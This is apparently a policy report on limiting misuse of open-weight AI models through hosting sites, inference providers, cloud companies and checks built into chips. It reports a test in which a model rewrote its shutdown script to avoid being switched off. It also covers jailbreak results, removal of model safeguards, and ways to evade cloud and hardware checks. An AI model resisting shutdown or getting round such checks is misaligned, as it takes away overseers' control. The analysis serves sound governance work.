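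Restrictions that do exist tend to get lost as people pass models on. The terms are voluntary entries in a model's description, so they carry over only if each new publisher restates them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories to test whether such terms reach derivative models. If four in five publishers restated the terms, only about a third of the restrictions would survive five rounds of reuse.

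*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares licence labels along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences written for machine learning, which can prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in 55.8 per cent of the steps from dataset to model, but only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. In 78 per cent of those later steps, the application had a permissive label instead. Of 321 applications that use the code-writing model StarCoder and have a known licence, 314 had dropped the model's terms.

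These results concern licence labels, and losing a label doesn't cancel the original terms. Many programmers may have meant to license only their own code. Jewitt and colleagues studied only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face, and did not measure what happens when someone removes a model's refusals and re-uploads it. People who do this are probably no more careful about the licence than others who reuse models.

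### Inference providers

Inference providers handle the requests sent to a model, so they are better placed than hosting sites to stop misuse. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers filters that customers can put around open models. The security company PointGuard AI tested these filters on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model that is now old, in *Testing DeepSeek-R1 vs. Qwen-2.5*. The model failed 37.6 per cent of jailbreak tests without the filters and 5 per cent with them, and its failure rate for toxic answers fell from 14.8 to 4 per cent.

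This is a large improvement from an outside company's filters, but PointGuard AI's overall risk score fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of ten because the model still failed often in other critical areas. With the filters, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 23 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent without them. A provider that keeps logs could notice the failed attempts and close the account before the fifth attempt.

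More recently, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in August 2026. Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface, with and without guardrails, the extra controls that a provider runs around a model. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists 36 evaluations: 16 of abilities, 13 of behaviour and willingness to help with dangerous uses, and 7 of resistance to attack. DeepSeek commissioned the study but did not design the tests or review the findings, and the two sides agreed the fee in advance.

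One test checked whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro would let itself be switched off. The model worked on a task in an environment with a script that would shut it down once the task was done. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with DeepSeek's own guardrails. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

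Guardrails cut the rewrite rate from 40 to 12 per cent, a fall of 70 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Faisal notes that the public summary doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 25 with guardrails and 25 without, the model rewrote the script three times with them and ten times without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The model also showed signs of test awareness in 80 per cent of the runs without guardrails, and Concordia AI advises interpreting the result with care. The test measured the model's own behaviour, with nobody trying to get past the guardrails, so it is little evidence of how well a provider can stop a criminal customer.

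Concordia AI's jailbreak tests are more relevant to misuse. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area with the smallest gain, the guardrails recovered less than half of the points lost to the attacks.

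These guardrails don't come with the downloaded weights, and DeepSeek's release policy now reflects this. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company published new rules on 3 December. Under these rules, a model needs separate approval for hosted use and for the release of its weights, and DeepSeek tests the model without guardrails before releasing the weights.

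Providers vary in how much they filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the same model can give different answers and refusals depending on the platform that serves it. If nine out of ten providers filter well, they stop attackers who use whichever service they already have, but only delay those willing to look for the tenth.

Customers can also avoid filters through reputable providers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes services, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, that let customers bring their own model and don't add refusals. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, though, and customers who use shared machines instead may face the guardrails again.

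Inference providers have good reasons to offer unfiltered models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused requests from Hugging Face investigators, who had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse and did the work on their own copy of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face later recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse. Providers could meet much of the same need by offering unfiltered models only to customers whose identity they have checked, and logging what those customers do. This wouldn't suit investigators who can't let evidence leave their premises, but it would suit many others.

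### Cloud companies

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows a customer's name and means of payment. It can also measure how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. These measurements are often enough to recognise the training of a large model, which keeps many linked chips busy for weeks. The company can't use them to recognise a stripped model, because stripping changes the values of some weights but not how many there are, so the model needs the same memory and computing as the original.

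To find out more, the company would have to inspect the machine. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical ability. Routine inspection would drive away hospitals and banks, which expect their data to stay private. Inspecting a machine only after a complaint, such as a report of an attack coming from it, would be easier to defend. Remote attestation might one day let the company check the software without reading the data.

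For now, the main tool is checking customers' identities. Tan mentions that customers can get around these checks by using shell companies to hide the real owner, using virtual private networks to hide their location, or spreading a large job over several data centres. Still, a false identity costs money, and a gang has to replace it each time it loses an account.

American law required little of this in the spring of 2026. Tan explained in May that Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips they were not allowed to buy, even in data centres inside the United States. The Biden administration had taken limited steps against such rentals in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the second Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect. The House of Representatives had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. The revised bill would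 define remote use of chips as an export. If it became law and the Commerce Department issued regulations, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were not subject to restrictions or had a licence.

These proposals aim to slow China's AI development, so they are poorly suited to stopping criminals. Tan suggests requiring an audit when a customer exceeds some threshold of computing power. Tan describes one Chinese company renting 2,300 chips and another renting 15,000, but a gang needs only about 16 to run a very large open model. A threshold low enough to cover the gang would also cover a great many ordinary start-ups. A list of restricted companies wouldn't help either, because the gang won't be on it.

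In Europe, companies may instead face liability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that under the European Union's revised product liability directive, commercial distributors, hosting platforms, cloud providers and fine-tuning services would be liable for foreseeable harm from defective or missing safeguards. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it applies when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering. The argument seems stronger against a company that sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards than against one that only rented out the machine it ran on, since the machine worked as it should. Liability also has no effect on the volunteers who share model files for free, and they do much of the distribution.

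### How much hardware an attacker needs

An attacker can avoid inference providers and cloud companies by owning a machine with enough memory. For a model to run at full speed, all its weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the computing. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs has only 1,128 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at the same 4 bits and fits on a single consumer graphics card.

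| Model size | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Hardware | Download time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion weights | 1,500 GB | Two servers with eight GPUs each | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 372 GB | Half of one such server | 50 minutes |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card | 2 minutes |

If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, sixteen cost $48 an hour, and the gang in the earlier example could run the largest model in the table for about six weeks on its $50,000. Buying the two servers would cost many times that, so the gang has to use a cloud company or an inference provider, or accept a smaller or slower model.

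Slower hardware may be good enough for some attackers. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, or 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A workstation with no data-centre GPUs, but enough ordinary memory to hold the model, might read 200 gigabytes a second and so produce at most ten tokens a second. A task of 43,000 tokens, the average in Artificial Analysis' tests, would take at least 72 minutes. That is too slow for attacking thousands of targets at once, but it could still be of use to someone prepared to spend weeks looking for a vulnerability in one hospital's software.

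Models that fit on a consumer graphics card are the hardest to control. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* notes that models stripped of their safeguards can run on such hardware once compressed. According to *Beyond Training*, there is no shared way to monitor a model that runs on a customer's own machine without a commercial service, and the share of AI use that takes this form is growing as open models approach the frontier.

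It is hard to say how soon today's best abilities will fit on one card. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times too large, so the model size needed for its abilities would have to halve between four and five times. If better training halved that size every six months, a card-sized model would match GLM-5.2 in a little over two years. If each halving took four months, it would take about a year and a half. Some abilities may take longer, because a small model has less room for detailed factual knowledge.

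The share of open-model use that goes through hosted services is also uncertain, because no public count covers all open-model use. OpenRouter counts requests through its own marketplace, Hugging Face counts downloads, and neither measures how often people run models on their own hardware. For enforcement, the share among attackers matters more, and it is probably lower because attackers have more reason to avoid services that keep logs.

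How much misuse the checks prevent depends heavily on how many attackers would use a hosted service or a rented machine. Suppose 70 per cent would, the checks stop half of them, and half of those stopped manage to run an equally good model at home. The checks then prevent 17.5 per cent of misuse. If smaller models reduce that 70 per cent share to 30 per cent, the same checks prevent only 7.5 per cent.

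### Would a ban work at hosts and clouds?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks outside enforcement could support a much tougher policy, in which the US government reviews open-weight models and bans any that fail. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models in August 2026. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but argues that a ban on those that fail review could be enforced, though many people doubt it. Bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach those companies. A banned model might survive underground, but MacCarthy expects ordinary companies and users to find it as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. MacCarthy also points out that governments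 ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some offenders get them anyway.

Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposing view. He says that people share weights around the world within minutes of publication, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

Peng is right that a ban can't keep people from getting the file. On an ordinary fast connection, "minutes" is accurate for a small model. The largest take a few hours, but that makes no difference when a ban would come days or months after release. MacCarthy has a point about using the largest models, because someone with a 1.5-terabyte model and no servers still has to rent them. The argument mostly fails for a 15-gigabyte model, which an attacker can download from a hosting site in two minutes and run without a cloud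 company.

Even with large models, attackers would not necessarily have to use American companies. They could download models from ModelScope, a Chinese site, and Tan describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips from data centres in Indonesia and Japan. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child pornography networks and scam centres. The ban depends heavily on this cooperation because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Without China's help, the original developer could go on offering a banned model to everyone outside the United States.

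The dark web comparison also supports MacCarthy's argument less than it first seems to. MacCarthy lists stolen card details and cyberattack capabilities among the things sold there, and the people who buy them are the ones a ban most needs to stop. A gang that already buys there could get a banned model too, but it would probably be a worse product. Fewer volunteers would compress, test and package stripped models, and buyers would have to worry that the file contained malware meant for them.

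Peng's claim that only legitimate users would stop is doubtful for a similar reason. The booters that returned after the police seizures had lost most of their visitors, few of whom were legitimate users. A ban at hosting sites would deter the many people who misuse a tool because it is easy to find, although they are less likely to succeed at anything serious.

Checks at cloud companies could therefore matter most in the first months after a release, when only a very large model has a given ability and many attackers have to rent machines to run it. If the same ability takes a year and a half to reach a consumer graphics card, and defenders can fix most of the exposed vulnerabilities in six months, the checks will have covered the most dangerous period. If defenders take three years, attackers will be running the model at home long before the fixes are finished.

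## Checks built into chips

A gang that buys its own GPUs avoids a cloud company's checks, but a check built into the GPU would come with the chip. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* (2026) proposes, as a hedge, that GPUs refuse to load any model without a valid safety certificate. Nvidia designs most of the hardware people use for the largest open models, so a check it adopted would reach most people who run one on new equipment.

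### A safety certificate for models

The proposal borrows the idea from the web. When a browser connects to an "https" site, the site presents a certificate signed by an organisation that the browser's maker trusts. If the certificate is missing or invalid, the browser warns the user, so site owners who want visitors get a valid one. Similarly, a developer who wants people to be able to run a model would get a certificate for it from a safety authority. The check would go into CUDA, the Nvidia software that programs use to run calculations on its GPUs. New GPUs generally need a recent version of CUDA, so people who bought them to run a huge future model would also get the check.

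The comparison with web certificates makes the task look easier than it is. A web certificate shows that whoever runs a site controls its address and can encrypt the connection, which a program can confirm in seconds. It doesn't show that the site is legitimate, and many fraudulent sites have one. A model certificate would have to show that the model is safe, and nobody yet knows how to establish that, as the proposal acknowledges. People also have no reason to tamper with their browser's checks, which protect them, whereas someone who wants to run a model stripped of its safeguards would want to disable the GPU's check and may own the GPU.

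The proposal suggests a stand-in for judging safety, which is to certify models exactly as their developers released them and reject altered copies. This would also block harmless fine-tuned versions, so the check would apply only to dangerously capable models, for example those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter protections. The proposal leaves open who would issue certificates, how they would judge safety, where in the GPU the check should sit, and why Nvidia would agree to limit what its customers can run.

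It would also be hard to limit the check to dangerous models. A GPU receives blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply them, without a label such as "GLM-5.2", and nothing in the numbers shows what the model can do. Size is one of the few relevant properties a chip could measure, so a practical version might require a certificate for any model with more than, say, 100 billion weights. That would cover stripped copies of today's best open models, but it would miss a 30-billion-weight model that matched them two years later.

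### How a chip can prove what it is running

A check in CUDA alone probably wouldn't last, because CUDA is software and the owner of a computer can modify or replace software. One commenter on the proposal recommended building the check into the chip, as Apple does with the iPhone, which won't run software that Apple hasn't signed. The commenter's suggestion relies on remote attestation, which Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains in detail. Applied to model certificates, it would work roughly like this:

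1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate vouching for it. The design is supposed to keep everyone, including the chip's owner, from reading the key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
3. The chip computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The approved software then computes a hash of the model.
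4. A verifier, which is a server belonging to whoever enforces the rule, sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the hashes on its list.
6. If everything is in order, the verifier sends a signed permission and the chip runs the model. Otherwise, the chip refuses.

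Most of the first five steps already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 has a key fused in at manufacture, checks its firmware at start-up, and can produce signed reports. Chip makers sell these features for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so that the cloud company can't read it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists similar products from Intel, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In April 2026, Ansari described Nvidia's version as unable to cover work spread over several GPUs. That limit seems to have eased, because the commenter had used Kimi K3 through Tinfoil, a company that runs open models in this protected mode, and Kimi K3 is far too big for one GPU.

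The sixth step doesn't exist for models. The customer demands the report and withholds data if it looks wrong, but the chip still works for anyone who doesn't ask for one. Gloria Z also points out that a report covers only one virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the real one), and the operator could start another beside it with a different model. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1 per cent of its computing this way, it would have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, enough to run six copies of a model that needs 16.

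Hashing a model is also harder than hashing a program. People compress the same model in different ways, and a large model is spread over several GPUs, so no single chip holds all of it. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed scheme could allow two very different models to share a hash. The check also has to cover everything else that affects the model's answers. For example, people often distribute a fine-tune as a small add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged, so a chip that hashed only those weights would approve the model and miss the add-on.

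### Which rule should the chip enforce?

Suppose a hobbyist has fine-tuned GLM-5.2 to write better Welsh poetry, a student has a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, and a criminal gang has a copy with the safeguards removed. Which of them can run their version depends on the rule the chip enforces.

| Rule | Hobbyist's fine-tune | Compressed copy | Stripped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden models | Runs | Runs | Runs after any small change |
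| List of approved models | Blocked unless certified | Blocked unless certified | Blocked |
| Time-limited licence for the chip | Runs on a licensed chip | Runs on a licensed chip | Runs on a licensed chip |
| Weights encrypted by the developer | Possible only if the developer allows it | Possible only if the developer allows it | Nobody can make one without breaking the protection |
| Compulsory filter | Runs behind the filter | Runs behind the filter | Runs behind the filter |

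A list of forbidden models catches only exact copies, like a hosting site's list of known files. Slightly changing one of the model's 744 billion weights would evade it, and a download site could do this automatically for every visitor. The chip could look for approximate matches instead, but a stripped copy differs only slightly from the original. A test loose enough to catch every variant would probably catch the original too.

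A list of approved models would block the gang's copy, but also the hobbyist's poetry model and the student's compressed model. The authority could easily fix the student's problem by compressing the original itself and approving the result. The hobbyist needs someone to certify that the poetry model is still safe. The authority could test whether it still refuses harmful requests, but an attacker could train a model to refuse the test questions and comply with other harmful requests.

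An approved list also protects no better than the approved models' refusals. A gang limited to the official copy of GLM-5.3 could still use the simple techniques that usually got past its safeguards in Anthropic's tests. The list would therefore help more with models whose refusals are hard to bypass.

Time-limited licences control who can use a chip for computing, whatever model they run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence as a signed message that lets one chip do a set amount of work. A meter on the chip measures the work, for example in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another licence. Each licence names the chip and has a serial number, so the owner can't copy it to other chips or use it twice. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent,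 in which customers buy licences to unlock some features of their processors.

If the gang rents its GPUs, the licences belong to the cloud company, and the authority can't cut off the gang without cutting off other customers. Licences could be more useful against a provider that refuses to check its customers, because the authority could decline to renew them. If licences last three months, the provider's licences would have about six weeks left on average.

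Encrypting the weights would give a developer much more control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, sign statements about them and enforce rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. A developer could release a model encrypted so that only these devices can decrypt it, and only with chosen safeguards running. But this requires the developer's cooperation, so it isn't an independent outside measure, and it does nothing about weights that are already public.

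A compulsory filter would let the chip run any weights, but only inside approved software that screens requests and answers. Its appeal is that nobody has to certify the model. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* mentions a related idea, having hardware attest that a model has particular safety features. A compulsory filter would still struggle with dual use, as filters on closed services do. A companion report on FlexHEG, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that a chip can't recognise malicious use because the malice usually lies in what someone does with the result. The filter might have refused requests from Hugging Face's investigators even on their own copy of GLM-5.2.

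An approved list and a compulsory filter also both require the chip to detect when it is running a language model. Otherwise, an attacker could disguise the work as a weather simulation. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. The alternative is to require approval for every program a GPU runs, which would be a serious loss to scientists and engineers who write their own.

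### How soon, at what cost, and how secure?

Ansari reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and rated 20 kinds of hardware control on a four-step scale, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings most relevant to open-weight models are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing customers | Deployable now |
| Checking cloud customers' identities | Near-term: needs engineering |
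| Locating chips by software | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists determined attackers who hold the chip | Needs research and development |
| Licences and off-switches in hardware | Needs research and development |
| Several governments jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

A safety certificate for models isn't among the 20, but the most similar ones need research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The proposal's author has built a proof of concept on AMD's confidential-computing technology, which suggests that the basic logic works but doesn't show that the check would withstand a GPU owner's attempts to remove it.

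The circuitry itself might use only a small share of a chip's transistors. In one off-switch design that Ansari describes, each security block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that proper defences against tampering would need more. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

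Sealed enclosures could be a bigger expense. O'Gara and colleagues say that the enclosures complicate cooling and repairs, and that even rare false alarms would matter in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day. These would be a nuisance if each alarm paused a chip, and very costly if each destroyed one.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer starting in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. This estimate covers only the development of leading models, for which old chips soon become too slow. Old chips can still run finished models, so protection against misuse would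 take longer. By then, a model with GLM-5.2's abilities may well fit on a consumer graphics card, so checks in new chips would have to target the larger models of the 2030s.

Firmware would be quicker to change, but it depends on the security already in the chip. Gloria Z notes that researchers have defeated confidential-computing hardware with physical attacks. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if evading it costs companies and criminal groups more than complying. That argument is reasonable for a chip licence, since a physical attack has to be repeated on every chip. It is weaker for a software flaw, which everyone can use once one person finds it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that breaking a single device may be enough to defeat weight encryption, because the attacker can then copy the model out.

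### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its chips for a particular purpose. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card designed to detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed. This limiter relied on the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that connects a card to the computer) checking one another.

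In March, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver that removed the limit. In May it put a revised limiter into more cards. By August miners had software that restored about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored all of it. The limiter slowed miners to some extent for about 15 months.

A stripped model would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which was a single, distinctive computation, because it performs the same computation as the original model with slightly different numbers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make the limiter work, since it sold separate cards for mining. However, miners put a lot of effort into unlocking cards because they could earn money from each one, and dedicated security hardware would probably last longer than the 2021 design. Fifteen months might also be a valuable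 delay if defenders used it to patch their systems. But a model check, like the limiter, would not cover cards sold before it was introduced.

### Chips already sold and chips from elsewhere

Suppose there are 10 million AI chips when enforcement begins, the total doubles every year, and every new chip has the check. After three years, only 12.5 per cent of chips would lack it. The table also shows the result if manufacturers outside the scheme made a tenth of the new chips.

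| Years since enforcement began | All chips | Without the check, if all makers take part | Without the check, if a tenth of new chips come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million (100%) | 10 million (100%) |
| 1 | 20 million | 10 million (50%) | 11 million (55%) |
| 2 | 40 million | 10 million (25%) | 13 million (33%) |
| 3 | 80 million | 10 million (12.5%) | 17 million (21%) |

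The percentage of chips without the check falls quickly, but their number falls only as they wear out. At 16 chips per copy, 10 million chips could run 625,000 copies of a very large open model. An attacker needs only one copy and can choose which chips to use, so it matters little that most chips have the check. Old chips may become easier to buy as data centres replace them and sell them second-hand. Starting late makes this worse. If the check took two years to design and the stock kept doubling every year, 40 million chips would lack it when it was introduced.

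Firmware updates could add some checks to existing chips. Large cloud companies would probably install them if the law required it, but an attacker would keep the old firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore recommends a register of older chips, with inspections. It predicts that the register would have good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of data-centre chips. Those companies can also screen their customers, so a chip without the checks is less worrying in a reputable data centre than in the hands of a stranger. But the register would have to be almost complete to stop a gang from getting 16 chips.

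*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. It accepts that malicious people could use these cards to run or fine-tune models, but argues that they would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights, because FlexHEG devices would protect the weights. This argument fails for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. The paper also says that restricting new consumer cards would achieve little, as nobody could realistically recall the existing ones. That is probably right, but it means a chip scheme can do very little about models that fit on one consumer card.

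The last column of the table may be optimistic. Huawei designs AI chips in China and has no obvious reason to install a check that an American authority controls. China could require its own check, perhaps under an agreement with the United States, but either government might then suspect the other of exempting its favoured users. American law could reach AMD, Google and Amazon, which also design AI chips. Ansari warns that the approach depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. Ansari also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls lead a rival country to develop its own chips faster. A check that foreign customers disliked could have the same effect, which would increase the market share of chipmakers outside the scheme.

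### What Congress is considering

The main American bill on chip security would require much less than a model check. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced in May 2025, would make manufacturers build location verification into chips before exporting them, Reuters (2025) reported. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as large-scale. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who helped design the bill's approach, originally wanted rules that would also keep unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters.

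In the toughest version, a server sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the connection may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

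Chip makers dispute how ready the technology is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100 chips.

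The House committee's March 2026 text doesn't require this method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that would also allow periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

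A location check doesn't detect which model a chip is running, and the bill covers only exported chips, so a gang using GPUs in Ohio would be unaffected. Location checks could still help indirectly with open-weight models. Fewer chips would end up in unsupervised data centres, and manufacturers would have to build some of what a licence would need, such as protected keys and servers that check signed replies.

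### Who would want such a chip?

Chip makers have some commercial reasons to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might allow more exports if they could verify where chips went and what people did with them. Manufacturers could also enforce their own terms, such as Nvidia's restrictions on using gaming cards in data centres. Gloria Z sees another incentive in confidential computing, which AI companies already buy because it lets them promise users privacy.

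Customers pay for the first five steps of attestation because they want proof that a machine is protecting their data. Hardly any would pay extra for the sixth, which could lead a chip to refuse their work. A manufacturer that added this step on its own could lose sales to one that didn't. A model check would therefore almost certainly need a law covering all the major suppliers at once.

Many people would oppose such a law because of what else a government could do with it. O'Gara and colleagues worry that the same tools could support surveillance or suppress legitimate activity. The privacy concern has a fairly good technical answer. A chip could check a model against a stored list of approved models and report only that it had followed the rule, without revealing the user's requests or even which model it was running. FlexHEG's designers also want the guarantee processor to be open source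 so that outsiders can look for hidden monitoring, though outsiders would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design.

Concentrated power is a harder problem. Whoever controls an approved list decides which large models people may run, and a government could remove a model from the list for political reasons. Large AI companies could lobby for certification rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Countries that import their chips would depend on a foreign authority for permission to use them. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would concentrate control further. Checking only the most capable models would limit the damage, but people would most want to keep those models out of a single authority's control.

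Petrie and colleagues propose dividing the power by requiring several governments to sign a licence. If every government must approve each renewal, any one can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If chips keep working until all the governments agree to stop them, no single government can abuse the system, but any one can protect a provider that serves criminals. A majority vote avoids both problems, though a country that expects to be outvoted would have good reason to buy its chips elsewhere.

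## Cyberattacks

Outside enforcers have more ways to counter hacking than most other misuse of open-weight models. Attackers usually repeat an attack against many targets, an AI agent can use millions of tokens on each target, and defenders can fix the weakness the attack exploits. Researchers have also measured this threat unusually well. Government institutes and security companies tested several leading open models within weeks of their release in summer 2026.

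### Who attacks, and how

An attacker can break into a hospital's network using a stolen password, a deceptive email or a vulnerability in an internet-facing program. Epoch AI explains that using a vulnerability requires both finding the flaw and building an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, for example to run the attacker's own commands. Once inside, the attacker moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords, until they reach the patient records or the backups.

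De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects open models to strengthen people with little skill, criminal syndicates and state-sponsored hackers. Novices gain abilities they lacked, and syndicates can attack more victims with the same staff. State groups already employ skilled people, so they mostly gain speed. Criminals and states also choose targets differently. A gang after money will attack whichever hospital is easiest to break into, so a hospital that patches its software quickly can often divert it. A state group may want one particular ministry's files and keep trying for a year to get them.

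### How far open models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use this time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens.

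The second was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps from first access to final goal, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (4 months older) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months older) |
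| 32-step network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months older) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7 months older) |

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

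AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better harness might fix it without changing the model.

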